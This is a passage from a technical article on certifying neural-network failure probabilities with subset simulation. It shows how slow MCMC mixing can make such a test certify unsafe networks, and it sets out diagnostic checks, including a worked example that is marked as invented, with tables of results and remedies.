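With N = 2 and a kernel that never moves, each replacement is an exact copy of the remaining particle, so the level stops rising. Unless one of the two initial inputs was a failure, the run then counts up to m and issues the certificate, whatever the network's true failure probability. A network that fails on one input in ten would get a certificate for p below 10⁻¹⁰ in 81% of runs.

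In a simple model of the cases in between, each replacement never moves with probability q and otherwise ends up completely fresh. Working through the possible states of the two particles shows that the level then climbs at 1 − q² times the ideal speed, measured in the logarithm of the probability. A test designed for p_c is therefore about as strict as an ideal test for p_c raised to the power 1 − q². If two replacements in three never move, a certificate for 10⁻³⁵ is about as strong as an ideal one for 10⁻¹⁹. If nine in ten never move, it is about as strong as an ideal one for 2 × 10⁻⁷.

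The settings that Tit and colleagues used on MNIST, 40 moves per replacement and a step size near 0.8, would move nearly all replacements at first on a linear score, but only about one in ten by p = 10⁻⁹. By a rough calculation, a linear network with a failure probability of 10⁻¹³ would usually pass the 200 or so steps and be certified as having a failure probability below 10⁻³⁵. The moves may mix better on the scores of real MNIST networks, but the test doesn't check whether they do.

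For a finite number of moves, Tit and colleagues rely on their Proposition 4, the earlier result that the error shrinks exponentially with T if the proposal density has a positive lower bound.

On the full latent space, pCN fails even a weaker version of this condition, one that only requires the proposal density from every starting point to be at least ε times the input density. Candidates proposed from a point x concentrate around √(1 − b²)·x, and far from there their density falls to zero faster than the standard normal density, so no ε > 0 meets this requirement.

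Restricting the latent vectors to a large ball makes the assumption hold, but ε is then tiny in high dimensions. Two typical latent vectors for an MNIST digit are about 40 apart. A pCN step with b = 0.5 shrinks this distance to 34 and adds noise with a standard deviation of only 0.5 in each direction. The two distributions of candidates therefore overlap by about 10⁻²⁵⁷, and ε can't be larger than the overlap. The overlap falls exponentially with the dimension d, roughly as exp(−(1 − b²)d/(4b²)). Even for the five inputs of ACAS Xu, it is only 0.6%.

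Even a large ε would give little assurance. The assumption means that with probability ε the proposal amounts to a fresh draw from the input distribution, and such a draw lies above the level with probability P(s(X) ≥ L). One move therefore produces a completely fresh particle with probability at least ε·P(s(X) ≥ L), and the chance that T moves all fail to do so is at most

(1 − ε·P(s(X) ≥ L))^T.

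This shrinks exponentially, as the proposition states, but even in the best case, ε = 1, a level with probability 10⁻¹⁰ needs around 10¹⁰ moves for each replacement. That is no better than plain Monte Carlo, and the test used between 20 and 40 moves.

The bound implies much slower mixing than the kernel achieves when the network rejects nothing. Without rejections, two pCN chains with b = 0.5 that start from typical MNIST vectors overlap by half after about 24 moves, or about 42 for a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels. The number of moves needed in this case grows only like the logarithm of d. How much the network's rejections slow the chain is unknown, and in the example with two regions they stop it from ever reaching the other region in practice. A bound that depends only on the proposal cannot distinguish that example from a case with no rejections.

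Slow mixing pushes the test's errors toward certifying unsafe networks. A run with a slow kernel can miss an unsafe network's failures and give the same result as a run on a safe one, so the test can certify unsafe networks at far more than the nominal error rate. If the run does find a failure, the tester can check that input, so a refusal to certify rests on a real example however badly the kernel mixes.

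Repeating the run may not expose the problem. On ACAS Xu, all nine wrong certificates recurred in each of ten runs. If the replacements were fresh, a network with p above p_c would have a 10⁻²⁰ chance of passing ten independent runs at a nominal error rate of 1%. Unless p was below 10⁻⁵⁰ in all nine cases, the replacements were far from fresh. On MNIST, ten runs on the same image also always gave the same answer, but this would happen whether the test worked or got stuck.

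## Checks that reveal slow mixing

A single run's estimate does not reveal slow mixing, but a tester can measure its effects with seven checks. Two come before the real run, three use data the run can log, and the last two need many more runs.

An example with made-up results shows how the checks work together. A tester wants the failure probability of a classifier for 32 by 32 colour images (d = 3,072) under uniform noise. The program moves latent Gaussian vectors with pCN, using N = 1,000, p0 = 0.1, T = 20 and a step size tuned to 44% acceptance. After eight levels, 20% of the last particles fail, and the program returns p = 2 × 10⁻⁹ with an error bar of 33% from the variance formula.

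### A linear score in the same dimension

The tester first replaces the network with s(x) = u·x − τ, choosing τ so that the exact p is about as small as the p expected for the network. The program then runs at least 20 times with the same N, T, p0 and tuning rule as the real test. This takes little computation because there is no network to run. The same test works for a kernel that moves pixels in a box if the program converts each pixel's noise e into g = Φ⁻¹((e/ε + 1)/2) and computes the score from g.

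The program fails if the average estimate differs from the exact value by more than two or three standard errors. At p = 10⁻⁹, independent particles give a relative error of 28% per run, or about 6% for the average of 20 runs. Clear bias suggests a programming mistake such as clipping, while large scatter suggests a poor step size. In the invented example, τ = 6 gives an exact p of 9.9 × 10⁻¹⁰ and the 20 runs average 1.04 × 10⁻⁹, so the program passes.

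This check cannot detect slow mixing in directions other than u, because the linear score doesn't depend on them. The two-sided score from the previous section is a harder test with a known answer. A good program with 1,000 particles should lose the left side in about 42% of runs. *The Geometry of Limit State Function Graphs and Subset Simulation* (2017) also constructs several functions designed to make subset simulation fail.

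### Plain Monte Carlo where failures are common

Next, the tester increases the noise until p is between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁴, counts at least 100 failures among independent draws, and compares the resulting estimate of p with the one from splitting, as Webb and colleagues did. Their five million draws took about an hour on the DenseNet. A lower estimate from splitting suggests slow mixing, especially if the gap widens as the noise decreases.

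The wrong classes that the network predicts are also worth comparing. If it predicts "cat" for a third of the plain Monte Carlo failures and for none of the failing particles, the splitting run has lost a failure region.

Plain Monte Carlo can also check the early levels at the noise level of interest. If a run estimates the probability of reaching its fourth level as 10⁻⁴, about 1,000 of ten million fresh draws should score above that level.

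In the invented example, ten million draws at larger noise contain 412 failures, so p is about 4.1 × 10⁻⁵. Ten splitting runs average 3.8 × 10⁻⁵ and find similar wrong classes. At the original noise, 1,080 of ten million draws reach the fourth level. Both direct estimates agree with splitting to within sampling error, so the run passes again. But these comparisons cover only four or five levels, and the network may fail in other ways when the noise is smaller.

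### Acceptance rate and squared jump at each level

At every level, the program should log the acceptance rate, the mean squared jump per coordinate, and the share of particles whose T candidates were all rejected. The share is needed because the averages can look good even when some particles never move. The table shows part of the invented log. The two correlations compare each particle before and after its 20 moves, and the last column counts the first-level survivors that still have descendants.

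| Level | Step size b | Accepted | Squared jump per move | Score correlation | Position correlation | Ancestors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | 45% | 0.257 | 0.02 | 0.06 | 100 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 44% | 0.118 | 0.05 | 0.30 | 61 |
| 4 | 0.33 | 45% | 0.050 | 0.04 | 0.60 | 31 |
| 6 | 0.24 | 43% | 0.025 | 0.09 | 0.78 | 15 |
| 8 | 0.18 | 44% | 0.014 | 0.08 | 0.87 | 8 |

The tuning rule keeps the acceptance rate near 44% at every level, so the rate looks fine even though the squared jump J falls by a factor of 18 between the first level and the eighth. For pCN, the position correlation after T moves is about (1 − J/2)^T, so reducing it to 0.1 takes around 4.6/J moves. That is 18 moves at the first level and about 320 at the eighth, where the program made only 20.

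Chains can mix slowly even when the mean squared jump is large. This measure averages over all coordinates, so it can be large even if a few directions move slowly. Particles confined to one failure region can also make long jumps within that region.

There is no standard threshold for these numbers. *Bayesian learning of the optimal action-value function in a Markov decision process* (2025) says that how to assess mixing in sequential Monte Carlo, the family of particle methods that includes splitting, is an open research question. Each stage usually makes too few moves for ordinary convergence tests to be reliable. One solution it describes, from Kantas and colleagues, is to keep moving the particles until their squared jumps show that they have diversified enough.

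### Correlation between start and end

For latent Gaussian vectors, the program can store each particle's position x before the moves and x′ after them, subtract the average particle from each set, and compute

position correlation = (sum of x·x′ over all particles) / (N·d).

The score correlation is the ordinary correlation between s(x) and s(x′). With 1,000 independent particles, its standard error is about 0.03, while the position correlation has a standard error below 0.001 in this example because every coordinate contributes to the estimate.

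The score correlation and the position correlation can differ widely. In the linear example at L = 4.26, ten moves at 44% acceptance reduce the score correlation to about 0.1, but the correlation in each of the other d − 1 directions is still 0.77. The invented run has the same problem at its eighth level, where the score correlation is 0.08 and the position correlation is 0.87.

A high position correlation is harmless if it comes from directions that don't affect the score, as in the linear example. A low one can also mislead, because one slow pattern can go unnoticed among 3,000 fresh coordinates. The tester can look for such patterns by recording about 20 features of each particle, such as the logits and the average noise in different parts of the image, and finding the weighted combination with the highest start-to-end correlation. Shuffling the end points among the particles shows how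 high a correlation chance alone produces.

*MCMC Can See Can't See* (Matsui Smola, 2026) gives theoretical support for this approach. For reversible samplers whose slow patterns are clearly separated from the rest, monitoring the slowest patterns becomes nearly optimal as sampling continues. But trial runs that stay in one region cannot reveal a slow pattern that involves another region.

Much recent work on sequential Monte Carlo monitors the particles' weights instead. *Adaptive sequential Monte Carlo for structured cross validation in Bayesian hierarchical models* (2025) fits a Pareto distribution to the largest weights and skips the kernel moves if the fitted tail parameter is at most 0.7 and the effective sample size is good. *Exploring Pareto smoothing in sequential Monte Carlo* (2026) fits the weights at every stage and uses the fit to smooth them. These methods can show that a tempered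 run raises β too fast, but they don't measure mixing, since ten identical copies have identical weights. With a hard threshold, every weight is zero or one, so there is no tail to fit.

### Distinct ancestors at the last level

Each particle can carry the index of the initial draw it descends from and pass it on to its copies. With N = 1,000 and p0 = 0.1, about 29 initial draws should still have descendants at the sixth level and 23 at the eighth if the moves refresh the score perfectly. In the invented run, only 15 and 8 do, so some families keep passing levels more often than others. Since the score correlation is low, particles must be inheriting something other than the score that helps them reach later levels.

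The family sizes also give an error bar from a single run. *Variance estimation in the particle filter* (2015) derives variance estimates by tracing ancestry, and *Variance Estimation in Adaptive Sequential Monte Carlo* (2019) studies them for runs that choose their own levels. Let w_a be the share of failing particles that descend from initial draw a, and K the number of levels including failure. If the program draws copies at random, the formula for the failure probability reduces to

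squared relative error ≈ (sum of w_a² over all ancestors) − K/N.

With perfect moves and p = 10⁻⁶, the sum averages about 0.058, which gives an error of 23%, the same as for independent particles. In the invented run, one family makes up 45% of the failing particles and the sum is 0.27. The error bar rises from 33% to 51%.

This error bar reaches its maximum of 100% when all failing particles have the same ancestor, no matter how large the true error is. *Numerically stable online estimation of variance in particle filters* (2017) avoids this problem by tracing each particle's ancestry back only a few generations. The resulting bias is small if particles soon stop depending on their earlier ancestors, which may not happen in a slowly mixing run.

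A large number of ancestors doesn't rule out slow mixing either, because all of them may lack a feature too rare to appear among the initial draws.

### Doubling the number of moves

The most direct test is to double T with everything else fixed, and keep doubling until the estimate stops rising. Each setting needs several runs (the invented example uses ten), because random scatter can hide a rise if each setting is run only once.

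| T | Average log₁₀ p | Standard deviation of log₁₀ p | Network runs per estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | −8.7 | 0.80 | 160,000 |
| 40 | −8.4 | 0.60 | 320,000 |
| 80 | −8.1 | 0.35 | 640,000 |
| 160 | −8.0 | 0.20 | 1.3 million |
| 320 | −8.0 | 0.15 | 2.6 million |

The original run was typical for T = 20, and the typical estimate is five times higher at T = 160. The average estimate at T = 20 may still have been correct. If the estimates are roughly lognormal, the average of log₁₀ p lies below log₁₀ of the true value by 1.15 times the squared standard deviation of log₁₀ p. At T = 20 this gap is 0.74, which accounts for the whole difference.

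A level result can also mean that extra moves aren't helping, as in the two-sided example, where particles can't cross the gap.

### Repeating the whole run

Finally, the tester fixes the settings, repeats the entire run 20 or 30 times with new random seeds, and lists every value of log₁₀ p. The standard deviation of these values shows how far off a single run can be, including errors that carry over between levels. In the invented example at T = 20, the error bar of 33% is about 0.14 on the log₁₀ scale, but the estimates vary by 0.80, a factor of six.

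The tester should report the standard deviation rather than the standard error, because the standard error shrinks as the number of runs grows. Webb and colleagues plotted error bars of three standard errors over 30 runs, which is about half a standard deviation. The bars were barely visible, yet the image estimates still changed when T increased.

Estimates of zero need a separate count because zero has no logarithm. In the MobileNetV2 test by Tit and colleagues, one setting is missing from the graph because its average log estimate was minus infinity.

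The list of estimates may also contain two clusters. *Niching Subset Simulation* (2022) describes 100 runs of subset simulation on a two-dimensional piecewise linear function, whose estimates formed two peaks. In a run that severely underestimated the failure probability, the particles had not explored the most probable part of the failure region. When the estimates form two clusters, the tester should average the estimates, including any zeros, rather than their logs, because averaging logs gives too little weight to the runs that found more failures. Thirty runs may still miss a rare cluster. If each run has a 1% chance of finding the main failure region, there is a 74% chance that all 30 will miss it.

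In the invented example, 30 new runs at T = 160 form a single cluster with no zeros. Their standard deviation is 0.20 and their average estimate is 1.1 × 10⁻⁸.

### The verdict and the remedies

The tester should reject the original result of 2 × 10⁻⁹. The acceptance rate and score correlation looked good, but 20 moves left the particles close to their starting points at the high levels, and the typical estimate rose fivefold with more moves. The better result is 1.1 × 10⁻⁸, with a single run typically off by a factor of about 1.6, provided the runs haven't missed a failure region.

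The runs in the last two checks used about 90 million network evaluations. At the speed of Webb and colleagues' DenseNet test, they would take about 18 hours, while plain Monte Carlo would take two and a half months to reach a 10% error.

| Symptom | Likely cause | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong average on the linear score | The kernel doesn't preserve the level distribution | Test the proposal with the score test switched off |
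| Splitting falls below plain Monte Carlo as noise decreases | Too few moves at the higher levels | Increase T, or change the kernel |
| Low acceptance and many particles that never move | Step too long | Shorten the step |
| High acceptance and a small squared jump | Step too short | Lengthen the step |
| Low score correlation, high position correlation | Too few moves for the other directions | Increase T to about 4.6/J, then see whether the estimate changes |
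| Far fewer ancestors than with perfect moves | Particles inherit a slow feature that helps them pass | Increase T and N |
| Typical estimate keeps rising with T | Particles still depend on their starting points | Keep doubling T, or change the kernel |
| Two clusters of estimates, or some zeros | Some runs lose a failure region | Increase N, and average the estimates rather than their logs |
| A wrong class is missing from the failing particles | The run lost that region or never found it | Search for failures of that class |

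### Failure regions that no particle enters

Every check can pass if no particle ever enters the main failure region. *Directional subset simulation method for reliability analysis* (2026) warns that important regions can also go undetected in structures with several failure mechanisms.

Suppose a linear score in 3,072 dimensions with Gaussian noise indicates failure when u·x reaches 6.5, which has probability 4 × 10⁻¹¹. A second failure region, where u·x is below −6, has probability 10⁻⁹. The combined score is max(u·x − 6.5, 8(−u·x − 6)), so on the negative side it stays very low until an input is close to failure. A run with 1,000 particles finds the second region only if at least one initial draw has u·x below about −5.35, which happens in about one run in 23,000.

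Also suppose that the second region exists only for latent vectors shorter than 60. At the original noise level, the typical length is 55 and nearly all vectors are shorter than 60. With noise 50% larger, the typical length is 83, so plain Monte Carlo finds only the first region and agrees with splitting. The runs also agree with one another, and adding more moves doesn't change the estimate, yet the reported probability is about 25 times too low.

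Following the gradient of the score to look for failing inputs can expose the error, but a search from a random input reaches the second region only if u·x starts below −4.61, which happens about twice in a million attempts. If the two regions belong to different wrong classes, the tester can search for each class separately, using that class's logit minus the correct class's logit as the score. The search for the second region's class then leads directly to that region and finds a failing input at distance 6 from the origin.

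If the boundary is flat, a failing input at distance r implies a failure probability of about Φ(−r), here 10⁻⁹, which contradicts the splitting estimate. Papaioannou and colleagues caution that such approximations can be far off in high dimensions or when the score is strongly nonlinear. Importance sampling does not assume a flat boundary. The program draws standard normal vectors centred on the failing input x\* and gives each failing draw x a weight of exp(|x\*|²/2 − x\*·x). In this example, 1,000 draws estimate the second region's probability with an error of about 8%.

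The tester can also seed a splitting run with failures from the search and see whether the kernel ever moves them to the original particles. The search result is only 6 from the origin, while a typical particle is at distance 55, so the tester should first add fresh noise at right angles to it and check that the network still fails there. The seeded run can reveal a missed region, but its estimate of p is not valid because the starting particles no longer follow the level distribution.

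*Mode Collapse Is Cheap to Detect* (Xu, 2026) uses a similar search to check neural samplers, networks trained to draw from a given distribution. One sampler had an effective sample size of 99% of the maximum while missing 87% of the probability. The search found the missing regions in test problems with 16 dimensions. Xu also checked whether quadrupling the number of starting points turned up more regions, and on that basis classed the search's result as reliable in 16 of 60 cases. Fifteen of those results were accurate, but in the other case both searches missed the same regions.

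No number of extra searches can prove that nothing is missing. Xu shows that for any finite set of queries, two distributions exist that match at every queried point, although one has nearly all its probability elsewhere. Similarly, Matsui Smola proves that for any finite list of convergence checks, some valid Markov chain can pass every check at every step without having reached its target distribution.
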